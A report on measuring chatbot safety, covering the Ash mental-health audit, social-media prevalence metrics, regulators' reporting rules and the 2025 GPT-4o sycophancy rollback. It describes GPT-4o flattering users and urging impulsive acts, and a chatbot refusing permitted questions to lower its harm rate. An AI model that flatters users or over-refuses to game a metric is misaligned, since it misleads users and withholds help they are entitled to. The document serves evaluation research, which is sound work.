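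Checking the flagged conversations gives a minimum for prevalence, provided that the judge worked on a random sample. The 90 confirmed cases in 100,000 conversations mean that at least 0.09% of the sample had the fault. To find a maximum, people also need to read some of the unflagged conversations. If they read 3,000 at random and found no faults, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.1% for the rate among unflagged conversations, or about 99 missed cases. The true rate in the sample would then probably be between 0.09% and 0.19%. People would read about 4,000 conversations in total, far fewer than either correction would need.

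### An audit of a mental-health chatbot

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited both kinds of conversation with Ash, a mental-health support chatbot, to find out how often a user showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and received no crisis resources, such as the number of the US suicide and crisis line. Four of the six authors work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, which also helped fund a fifth author's research.

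Ash can provide these in two ways. The chatbot can mention them in its replies, and a separate safety classifier monitors the user's messages and can display a banner. A conversation counts as a failure only if both miss the risk.

The researchers drew 20,000 random conversations of at least three messages each, half from September 2025 and half from December, from users who had agreed to share their data for research. An LLM judge read every conversation four times, because its answer could vary. If the judge flagged a conversation that the safety classifier had missed, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

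| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge runs needed for a flag | at least 1 of 4 | at least 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also caught by the safety classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed risk, no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The researchers raised the flagging threshold in December because September's rule had produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep reading. Flagged conversations fell by 61%, from 576 in September to 224 in December, but most of that drop came from the rule change. Of September's flags, 318 came from only one or two of the four runs and would not have counted under December's rule. That leaves 258 for September, and the fall from 258 to 224 could easily be chance.

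All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In the first, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the conversation. In the second, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash calmed a user who wanted to self-harm, and the user later wrote that the urge had gone away. That user had received crisis resources a week earlier and received them again three days later. Stamatis and colleagues rightly count all three as failures under their rule, but a reader would probably not consider them equally serious.

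So far, the psychologists had read only conversations the judge had flagged. To find out what the judge missed, the researchers drew a separate random sample of 600 of the 20,000 conversations. Clinicians read these without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided. They found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and Ash had provided crisis resources in all six.

The judge had flagged all 6 under December's rule, and 5 of the other 594. Its measured sensitivity was therefore 100% (95% confidence interval 54% to 100%), its specificity was 99.2% (98.1% to 99.7%), and its precision was 6 in 11.

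These figures show how imprecise a Rogan–Gladen correction can be. Under December's rule, the judge flagged 482 of the 20,000 conversations, or 2.4%. The correction lowers this to about 1.6%, or about 320 conversations with signs of risk. Across the specificity interval, the estimate ranges from about 100 to 420 conversations. The blinded sample gives a direct estimate of 1.0%, with an interval just as wide.

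### What the Ash figures measure

Stamatis and colleagues report failure rates of 0.38% and 0.015%, and an upper bound of 0.50%. The other two rates in the table are calculated from their counts.

| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 800 | 0.38% | Known failures as a share of conversations the judge flagged |
| 3 in 20,000 | 0.015% | Known failures as a share of all sampled conversations |
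| 0 in 600 | at most 0.50% | Failures as a share of all conversations, from the blinded sample |
| 3 in 80 | 3.75% | Known failures as a share of confirmed risks that the judge caught and the classifier missed |
| 0 in 6 | at most 39% | Failures as a share of conversations with signs of risk, from the blinded sample |

The rate of 0.38% depends heavily on how readily the judge raises a flag, and a judge with more false alarms would make Ash look safer. The 800 flags include many false alarms and combine two different thresholds. If the researchers had used December's rule in both months, they would have found the same three failures among 482 flags, a rate of 0.62%.

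The figure of 0.015% is a minimum, because the count includes only failures in conversations the judge flagged. Stamatis and colleagues try to allow for missed cases by dividing the three failures by the judge's lowest plausible sensitivity, 54%, which gives about 5.5 failures, or 0.028%. This assumes that Ash fails at the same rate in the conversations the judge misses as in those it flags. But Ash may well miss hints that are too vague for the judge to detect, which would make its failure rate higher in the missed conversations.

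That does not always happen. One user had invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the strength of the urge. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier missed it, but Ash understood and gave crisis resources.

The upper bound of 0.50% is the most trustworthy of the three published figures because it does not depend on the judge. It comes from applying the rule of three to 600 conversations with no failures. Only about 1% of the conversations showed any risk, so even a failure rate of 0.50% would mean that Ash failed in about half of those. Stamatis and colleagues note that this bound and the 0.38% are of the same order of magnitude, but the two rates have different denominators, so their similarity is not evidence that either is right.

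For a user who is thinking about self-harm, the important question is how often Ash fails people in that situation. The blinded sample contains only six such conversations. If Ash failed in 39% of them, it would still have a 5% chance of getting all six right:

(1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05

The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore about 39%, and the upper end of a two-sided interval is about 46%.

The 80 confirmed cases give a more precise estimate, but only for cases that the judge flagged and the safety classifier missed. In these, Ash itself failed to provide crisis resources 3.75% of the time (95% confidence interval about 0.8% to 10.6%). The rate among everyone at risk could be lower, because the classifier catches many other cases, or higher, because of cases the judge never flagged.

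The audit is good evidence that failures are a small share of Ash's conversations, at least among users who agreed to share their data, but it can't show that Ash is reliable when someone is at risk. To conclude that Ash fails in fewer than 5% of at-risk conversations, clinicians would need to review about 59 of them and find no failures. At the rate such conversations appeared in the blinded sample, finding 59 would require reading about 5,900 random conversations, roughly ten times as many as the clinicians read.

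## Why one overall safety score misleads

Suppose a company has a reliable rate for each category of fault, and someone adds up the rates to tell managers whether the chatbot is safer than it was last quarter. The total depends on choices unrelated to how carefully the company sampled or labelled conversations.

### How much each failure should weigh

In 100,000 conversations, model A has 10 mild failures and 1 severe one, while model B has 4 mild failures and 2 severe ones. To turn these into a single score, the company has to decide how many mild failures equal a severe one:

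| A severe failure counts as | Score of model A | Score of model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mild failure | 11 | 6 | B |
| 5 mild failures | 15 | 14 | B |
| 6 mild failures | 16 | 16 | Tie |
| 10 mild failures | 20 | 24 | A |

Anyone who thinks a severe failure is more than six times as bad as a mild one should prefer model A.

More data won't settle how much weight each kind of failure should get. Researchers could find out how often a confirmed delusion leads to a hospital stay, or how often flattery leads to a bad purchase, but how many bad purchases equal one hospital stay is a value judgement. They could ask clinicians or users what weights they would choose, but somebody would still have to decide whose answers to use. Counting failures doesn't avoid the problem, because it weights every failure equally, and few people would accept giving a flattering reply the same weight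 as an encouragement to suicide.

### How the mix of conversations changes the total

Suppose that a chatbot fails in 8% of personal conversations and 0.5% of coding conversations. (The disempowerment study found a similar gap between software and relationships.) If 10% of conversations are personal, the overall failure rate is:

0.10 × 8% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 1.25%

If the personal share then grows to 20%, the rate becomes:

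0.20 × 8% + 0.80 × 0.5% = 2.0%

The overall rate has risen by 60% with no change in the model. It can rise even when the model improves on every type of conversation. If the new version failed in 7% of personal and 0.4% of coding conversations, the overall rate with the new mix would be 1.72%, above the original 1.25%.

The usual remedy is to standardise, which means applying each month's category rates to the same fixed mix of conversations. With personal conversations held at 10%, the improved model scores 1.06%, correctly showing a fall. But users now have more of the conversations in which the chatbot tends to fail, and a company that reports only the standardised rate would hide that increase.

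The choice of mix can also decide which of two models looks safer. If 10% of conversations are personal, a second model that fails in 6% of personal and 1% of coding conversations would have an overall failure rate of 1.5%, higher than the original model's 1.25%. If 30% are personal, the second model's rate would be 2.5%, lower than the original's 2.75%. Standardising also doesn't correct for changes inside a category, such as a shift in personal conversations from dinner plans to divorces.

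### How social media companies measure prevalence

Social media companies had to choose safety metrics years before chatbots became popular. Facebook used to highlight its proactive rate, the share of removed posts that its software found before any user reported them. For hate speech, this rate rose from 23.6% to over 97%, according to *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021), published by Facebook's owner, Meta. Meta concedes there that the rate does not show what the company misses.

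A moderation system with a high proactive rate, the share of removed posts that software found, may still miss much of the hate speech on a platform. If people write 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 40, of which software found 39, the proactive rate is 97.5%, but 960 posts remain. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* cites internal documents in which Facebook's researchers estimated that the company acted on only 3% to 5% of hate speech.

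Meta treats prevalence as its most important metric. On a social network, this is the share of views that went to content breaking the rules. Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) compares measuring it to testing the air for pollutants. Reviewers label a random sample of views, so a post viewed a million times is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post viewed once. This weights each post by its views, and Meta acknowledges that doing so assumes a post's harm is proportional to its views.

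Meta publishes a separate figure for each category, usually as a 95% range. For violations too rare to estimate precisely, it gives only an upper limit, such as "no more than 4 views in 10,000".

YouTube's violative view rate is a single number that covers all its rules except those on spam. YouTube reported in *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* that 0.16% to 0.18% of views in late 2020 went to videos that broke a rule. The rate counts a view of a banned gambling video the same as a view of a video that endangers a child.

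Google paid the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett to assess YouTube's sampling. According to Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, YouTube sorts views into five groups, mostly by risk score, and has people label thousands of sampled views a day. Every day it uses the previous 90 days' results to decide how many views to draw from each group. Barnett judged the method statistically sound, with a quarterly margin of error of about 0.01 percentage points.

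That margin covers only sampling error. Barnett did not assess the quality of the reviewers' labels, which matters more. If reviewers wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 harmless views, the rate would rise by about 0.1 percentage points, ten times the margin.

The reporter Daisuke Wakabayashi raised a different objection when YouTube first published the rate in 2021. YouTube decides which videos break its rules, so the rate may fall if the company judges fewer videos to be violations. No independent auditor had checked the data, and YouTube withheld the total number of views.

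A chatbot company can use the same sampling methods as a social media company, but its results are harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can collect public posts and count the abusive ones, whereas a chatbot's log consists almost entirely of private messages, which Meta's prevalence figures leave out.

### When the definition or the labelling changes

In early 2025, YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling, and the violative view rate rose slightly, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. The rate would have risen even if people had watched the same videos as before.

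Labelling can change while the written rules stay the same. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise because Meta measured it better, not because views had really increased. At the end of that year, the Instagram figure rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

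A fall in a metric needs the same scrutiny as a rise. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) shows the prevalence of nudity on Facebook dropping from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models that helped it enforce the rules. But in March, Meta had announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that the next reports would also use AI to measure prevalence, so some of the drop may come from the new way of measuring.

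Meta reports each category separately, so readers can at least see which figure changed and look for an explanation. If the categories were combined into one score, redefining one fault would look like a change in overall safety.

When a company changes its labelling rule, it can keep its fault rates comparable by labelling one sample under both rules. For example, March's conversations might have a fault rate of 0.30% under the old rule and 0.45% under the new one. If April's rate is 0.48% under the new rule, the rise is small, but someone who compared it with the published 0.30% would see a 60% jump. This works only if the company still has the March conversations and is still allowed to use them.

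### Groups that an average hides

In August 2026, a California jury heard evidence in a case that 29 US states had brought against Meta. According to MLex (2026), an internal chat from 2023 showed that teenagers on Instagram saw eating-disorder content at 2.5 times the adult rate, and bullying, self-harm, hate and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, denied that the company had deliberately withheld such information.

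An average over all users can hide a difference between age groups. Suppose eating-disorder content makes up 0.10% of adults' views and 0.25% of teenagers' views, and teenagers account for a tenth of all views. The overall rate is then 0.115%, close to the adult rate.

Harm can be highly concentrated. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who leaked internal documents, told a UK parliamentary committee that a "tiny sliver" of hateful content could be concentrated in 5% of the population. If 0.05% of all views were of hateful content, and all of those views came from people who accounted for 5% of total views, then 1% of those people's views would be of hateful content.

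Two sides can therefore quote correct figures and seem to contradict each other. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted abusive comments aimed at US politicians before and after Meta relaxed its moderation in 2025. Targeted hate rose from 6,900 comments to more than 30,000, according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025, as The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports. On platforms where people produce hundreds of billions of posts and comments a quarter, 30,000 comments would hardly affect the average, however frightening they were for the politicians. (The group's totals have a weakness of their own, since they would also rise if people simply wrote more comments.)

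A low rate per view can also mean that a large share of people encounter the problem. Arturo Béjar, another former Facebook employee, told US senators about a survey in which 13% of Instagram users under 16 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. That sounds impossible to square with prevalence figures of a few hundredths of a percent. But if 0.05% of views break a rule and someone sees 500 posts a week, the chance of seeing at least one violation is:

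1 − 0.9995^500 ≈ 22%

Meta's prevalence figures would not count advances made in private messages. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Béjar proposes asking teenagers directly what happened to them in the last seven days. A chatbot company could do the same, although a survey, like user reports, would miss harm that users don't recognise.

### What happens when the score becomes a target

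A chatbot can lower its harm rate by refusing to answer. If 1,000 users ask about medicines and 20 of them get a dangerous answer, the rate is 2%. A new version that refuses half of these questions at random lowers the rate to 1%, but about 490 people who would have received a good answer get nothing. One of them may be a parent who wants to know whether a child has swallowed too many tablets. If the parent guesses instead, the log will show the refusal but not any harm that results.

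Any single metric can reward shortcuts, just as approval ratings can reward flattery. A company can make shortcuts harder to take by publishing a second metric that gets worse when people use them, such as the share of harmless requests its chatbot refuses.

Meta now does something similar by publishing the precision of its removals alongside prevalence. It reports in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, and that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Precision measures these mistakes against removals, while the 0.1% figure measures them against all content. The 0.1% looks much better mainly because very few posts come up for removal.

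Readers need both the number of enforcement mistakes and the prevalence of harmful content to see the trade-off between them. At the start of 2025, Meta cut back its enforcement to make fewer mistakes. It reported half as many mistakes, but violent content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09%, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta attributed the rise partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes and partly to people sharing more violent content.

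### What regulators require

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and maintain a relationship. From July 2027, their operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The report must describe how the operator detects and responds to suicidal thoughts, and how it stops the chatbot from encouraging them. The only number in the report is how many times the operator referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year.

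The referral count shows that a referral system is running. If a popular companion app reported zero referrals, its operator would need to explain why. The California Department of Public Health expects the data to show how often these chatbots make referrals, and plans to use the data for policy recommendations.

The number of crisis referrals a chatbot gives is a poor measure of its safety. If two operators each report 1,000 referrals, their chatbots may still perform very differently. The first chatbot might have had 1,000 conversations in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, given a referral in 950 of them and raised 50 false alarms. The second might have had 5,000 such conversations, given a referral in 800 and raised 200 false alarms. The first would have missed 50 conversations and the second 4,200. A rise in referrals from one year to the next could result from more users, more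 distress, a better detector or one that triggers too easily. The count also doesn't distinguish one person who receives twenty referrals from twenty people who receive one each.

The missed cases are likely to be the vaguer ones. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson describes a test in which a user wrote that they had been wondering about death lately, without any plan. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Nearly a dozen states now require companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help, and Hanson notes that most of these laws also require operators to report or publish total referrals.

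According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, an earlier version of the law would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot brought up the subject itself. Readers could then at least have seen what share of the detected cases led to a referral. The earlier version also called for regular independent audits. The final law limits the report to the listed items, so the report won't include the number of users or conversations.

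Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked much more detailed questions. In October 2025, it sent notices to four companies that run AI companions: Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* presents each company's numbers alongside a description of what the company did.

The numbers can mislead without the descriptions. Between July and September 2025, Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm, Chai 28 and Nomi 2. Chub AI had no figure because its terms of service did not mention self-harm. Character.AI had by far the most confirmed reports, but it was also the most popular of the four among Australian children and had 37 people working on safety, while Nomi and Chub AI had nobody dedicated to it. eSafety found that Chai, Nomi and Chub AI did not direct users to help when self-harm came up in their messages.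 A company can receive few reports because it has few users, because reporting is difficult or because its rules don't cover the harm.

eSafety also gives the share of each company's models that had a particular safeguard, which is another average with hidden weights. Nomi did not check the output of 33% of its models for pornography. That third included its main in-house model, so the share of conversations without a check could have been much higher.

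The regulator also asked for each detection tool's error rate. Chub AI had none, and Nomi had stopped recording them. Chai answered only "high", "medium" or "low". Character.AI said its methods did not produce such a figure, although it measured precision and recall. eSafety did not verify any of the companies' answers.

### When a single number is useful

Managers who decide whether to release a model have to say yes or no. They will weigh mild failures against severe ones whether or not anybody writes the weights down, and written weights are easier to challenge.

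A single number also makes it harder to pick favourable results. A company with twenty rates can nearly always find one that improved, and chance alone will often supply it. If none of the twenty has really changed and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Tracking the same score for years can also reveal a large trend. YouTube's violative view rate fell from 0.63–0.72% in late 2017 to 0.16–0.18% three years later. Small changes in policy or labelling are unlikely to explain the whole drop, although a steady loosening of standards could explain part of it.

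Béjar criticizes Meta's figures but wants more measurement. In testimony quoted by Fortune (2023), he urged lawmakers to make companies develop metrics that let outsiders track harm "as experienced by users".

These are good reasons for a company to commit in advance to publishing a few numbers, and to keep publishing them when they get worse, but it doesn't need to limit itself to one.

### Rates, limits and described cases

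The simplest alternative is a short list of rates with their intervals. If the counts for models A and B each came from one random sample of 100,000 conversations, the list would look like this:

| Failures per 100,000 conversations | Model A (95% interval) | Model B (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 (4.8 to 18.4) | 4 (1.1 to 10.2) |
| Severe | 1 (0.03 to 5.6) | 2 (0.2 to 7.2) |

The intervals overlap too much to tell from the data which model has fewer severe failures. Neither pair of scores in the earlier comparison, 15 against 14 or 20 against 24, showed this uncertainty. Labeling more conversations would help a company more than arguing over the weights.

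Dobi and colleagues designed Pinterest's system so that a single daily sample can supply many breakdowns. A chatbot company could likewise use one sample to report separate rates for personal and coding conversations, or for new and long-standing users. Each group's rate uses only part of the sample, so its interval will be wider than the overall rate's, and a small group may need extra conversations.

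For release decisions, a company can set a limit on failures in each category and reject any model that exceeds one. A large reduction in flattery then can't make up for even a small increase in encouragement to suicide that exceeds the limit. Setting the limits is still a value judgement, and a strict limit takes a lot of data to enforce. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300,000 random conversations without a severe failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. The company would also have to choose a model that barely passes every limit over one that narrowly fails a single limit but does far better on all the others.

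Readers can't tell from rates or limits what a "severe" failure looked like, so the company has to describe some of the cases it counted. OpenAI printed sample replies beside its mental-health figures in October 2025, but it chose them to illustrate good behaviour. The Ash audit was more useful for this because it described all three of its known failures. When there are too many failures to describe, a company could pick some at random from each severity level and paraphrase them to protect the users. Readers could then object if they disagree with what the company calls "mild".

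## When reviewers and metrics disagreed: the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update had scored well in tests and pleased the users who tried it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought something about it was off. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

### The checks before the release

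OpenAI makes such updates by training an existing model further. In the last stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes replies similar to the high-scoring ones more likely. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI made changes to memory, used fresher data, and added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

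In its account of 2 May 2025, OpenAI describes four main kinds of check:

| Check | What it involved | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly tests of direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide | Nothing that stopped the release |
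| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talked with the model at length | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Small A/B test | A small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. The company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

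The expert testers held their own conversations with the model rather than reading a random sample of users' chats. They judged it by OpenAI's Model Spec and their own taste, so they could notice a change that nobody had defined in advance.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed over 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that engineers built many versions of the update and A/B tested those that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH too readily prolonged conversations and validated users in over-the-top language.

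OpenAI had to decide whether its testers' subjective impressions were enough reason to hold back a model with good test results. It launched the model, and now calls that the wrong decision.

### Release and rollback

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. Complaints followed immediately. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

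The fault went beyond compliments. OpenAI found that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The rollback did not remove the problem entirely. The restored version dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. In March, before HH was released, Altman and other leaders received a stream of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had.

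OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. By October 2026, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits over harm they attribute to it, according to Digital Trends. Those lawsuits concern GPT-4o in general, and HH was live for less than a week, so they don't measure the effects of this one release.

### Why users' approval was poor evidence of safety

OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal that had held sycophancy in check. The thumbs ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI then looked at thumbs ratings again in the A/B test. Higher ratings there would show that the model had learned to earn approval, as it was trained to, but would be little evidence that its replies were good for people.

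Sharma and colleagues similarly reported in January 2026 that users gave above-average approval to Claude conversations with disempowerment potential. This held for all three kinds of distortion and across topics, so more generous ratings for chats about relationships can't fully explain it. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. The finding is therefore good evidence that approval ratings don't identify these conversations, but weaker evidence that users prefer the harmful replies to better ones.

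Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is trained to predict which replies people prefer and provides the reward signal when a chatbot is trained. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude write 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best from increasingly large batches. The model had been trained to favor honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. The share of disempowering replies among those picked barely changed as the batches grew. Favoring honesty and harmlessness seems to have offset the pull of users' approval without making disempowering replies much rarer, at least on these artificial prompts.

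An average rating can rise even if the users who get harmful replies dislike them. Suppose that 80% of ratings are positive. A warmer version raises this to 82% in ordinary conversations but goes badly wrong in 1% of conversations, and every one of those users gives a thumbs-down. The overall figure is still:

0.99 × 82% + 0.01 × 0% ≈ 81.2%

The new version would win the A/B test.

Return visits are just as ambiguous. People may come back daily because a chatbot is useful or because they depend on it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although unhappy people may have used it more.

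Ratings are still worth collecting because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A fall in approval is therefore a sensible reason to investigate, but the search for harm should continue even when approval rises.

### How good was the testers' warning?

The software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers' "vibe checks". OpenAI reached much the same conclusion, writing that the testers had noticed a problem in their own conversations that none of its other measurements covered.

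But the warning was vague, by OpenAI's account. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. A comment like "slightly off" gives a manager little to act on because it doesn't identify a specific problem that engineers can fix or count.

Three employees, however, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion was left out of the formal test results. In that case, the testers had a specific diagnosis that OpenAI did not pass on to the people making the decision.

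A bigger gap in the case for trusting testers is that neither OpenAI nor anyone else has published how often expert testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. The testers' warning about GPT-4o became famous because the launch went wrong, and false alarms would have attracted no attention.

### Deciding when the evidence conflicts

When reviewers and a metric disagree, it helps to check whether the metric would have looked different if the reviewers were right. Suppose reviewers suspect that a new version refuses more medical questions, but a reliable count in 10,000 random medical conversations shows no change. The count should be trusted over the reviewers' suspicion, because it measures exactly what worried them and they may have seen a few refusals by chance. In April 2025, none of OpenAI's metrics measured sycophancy directly, and its approval ratings would probably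 improve if the model became more flattering.

As a made-up example, suppose that 10% of updates make a model noticeably more sycophantic, and that A/B tests favour 80% of these but only 60% of other updates. Out of 1,000 updates, the tests would favour 80 sycophantic ones and 540 others. A favourable result would therefore raise the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to 80/620, or about 13%.

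Suppose also that testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates, whatever the A/B result. The value of their warning then depends on how often they feel uneasy about the others:

| Share of other updates that make testers uneasy | Chance that an update is sycophantic, given good A/B results and uneasy testers |
|---|---|
| 5% | 64% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 50% | 15% |

The missing false-alarm rate makes the difference between a probable fault and an unlikely one. Yet a company may not need to know it before acting. If a delay would reveal the fault, it is worth the cost whenever:

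chance of a fault × cost of a bad release > cost of the delay

Even at a 15% chance of a bad release, a delay makes sense if the release would do about seven times as much harm as the delay. A few days of investigation would have done much less harm than giving a sycophantic model to hundreds of millions of people and then hurriedly withdrawing it. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so it could have paused briefly, without much disruption, whenever its testers felt uneasy.

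That is a reason to pause a release, but not to block it permanently. If testers can't say what is wrong and a proper search finds nothing, the company eventually has to release the model or explain why it won't.

### What the A/B conversations might have shown

During such a pause, OpenAI could have read some of the conversations from its A/B test. In its account, OpenAI mentions only aggregate figures from that test, so we have to infer what a reader would have found.

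Suppose that plain flattery appeared in 4% of conversations with the old version and 10% with HH. A reviewer could have read 200 random conversations from each, mixed together and without version labels, in about 33 hours. On average, the reviewer would find 8 flattering conversations from the old version and 20 from HH. If the versions were equally flattering, a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in 20. The reviewer could also have shown examples to the people making the decision, which would have been more persuasive than describing a feeling.

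If the rates were 1% and 2.5%, the expected counts would be 2 and 5, a difference that would prove very little. OpenAI has not published the real rates. The speed of the public complaints doesn't show that the fault was common, because with 500 million weekly users even a rare fault would produce many complaints. The most dangerous conversations, in which ChatGPT encouraged a delusion or a reckless act, would probably have been too rare to appear in either batch.

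A reviewer who only compared the two versions would also have missed any flattery they shared. The March version was already sycophantic, so the reviewer would have needed to judge each conversation against the Model Spec too.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test results looked good. It also promised to give spot checks more weight, add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

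OpenAI kept its promise to measure sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model in August, gives results from a random sample of replies in early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. On a fixed set of prompts likely to draw out a bad response, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. Small A/B tests can therefore supply the information OpenAI lacked in April if someone first decides what to measure.

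The card gives no starting rate for real traffic, so readers can't tell how common sycophancy was before or after. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the judge that produced this score resembled the one used to measure the fall, some of the fall could come from the model learning what such a judge rates well. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models (2025)*, a review of the research, found that studies define sycophancy differently and seldom ask people whether they find replies sycophantic. Still, outside researchers have also found improvements. GPT-5.2 performed much more safely than GPT-4o in a study from City University of New York and King's College London, according to Digital Trends.

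It is harder to tell whether OpenAI now lets behaviour problems block a launch. By November 2025, its standard pre-release checks included tests for emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies on the hard emotional-reliance test fell from 98.6% for the October version of GPT-5 Instant to 94.5% for GPT-5.1 Instant, which means failures nearly quadrupled. Early A/B measurements also suggested a decline, but OpenAI had little confidence in that result because bad replies were rare and the tests were small. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate further. The decision is defensible, since the August version had scored only 68.8%, but it shows that evidence of worse behaviour does not automatically stop a release.

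OpenAI now has a formal barrier for some behaviour. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block a model even from use inside the company. OpenAI introduced these tests and other controls after a security incident and because of the model's hacking abilities. The April 2025 promise also covered qualitative signals, which these defined tests do not.

More recent figures from real conversations cover other faults. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often the model will produce disallowed content. It predicts that disallowed replies about mental health will fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of turns. Praising a plan for a soggy cereal cafe would not count, because bad business advice is not disallowed content.

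OpenAI has not publicly described stopping a launch because testers disliked how a model felt, though the public might not learn of a cancelled launch. The commercial pressure has continued. In October 2025, some users were complaining that GPT-5 was cold, and the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

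## Using sampled conversations to forecast failure rates

The A/B conversations that could have exposed the flattery in GPT-4o came from users who already had the flawed model. In June 2026, OpenAI published a way to get similar evidence before anyone uses a new model. The company takes real conversations that people had with an older model, has the new model write the next reply, then searches the replies for unknown faults and counts the known ones. Williams and colleagues call this *deployment simulation*. It is the most developed published method for combining open-ended review with counting, and it produces forecasts that the company can later compare with what happened.

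### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent traffic. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the rest. The part they keep is called the prefix.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet in the taxonomy.
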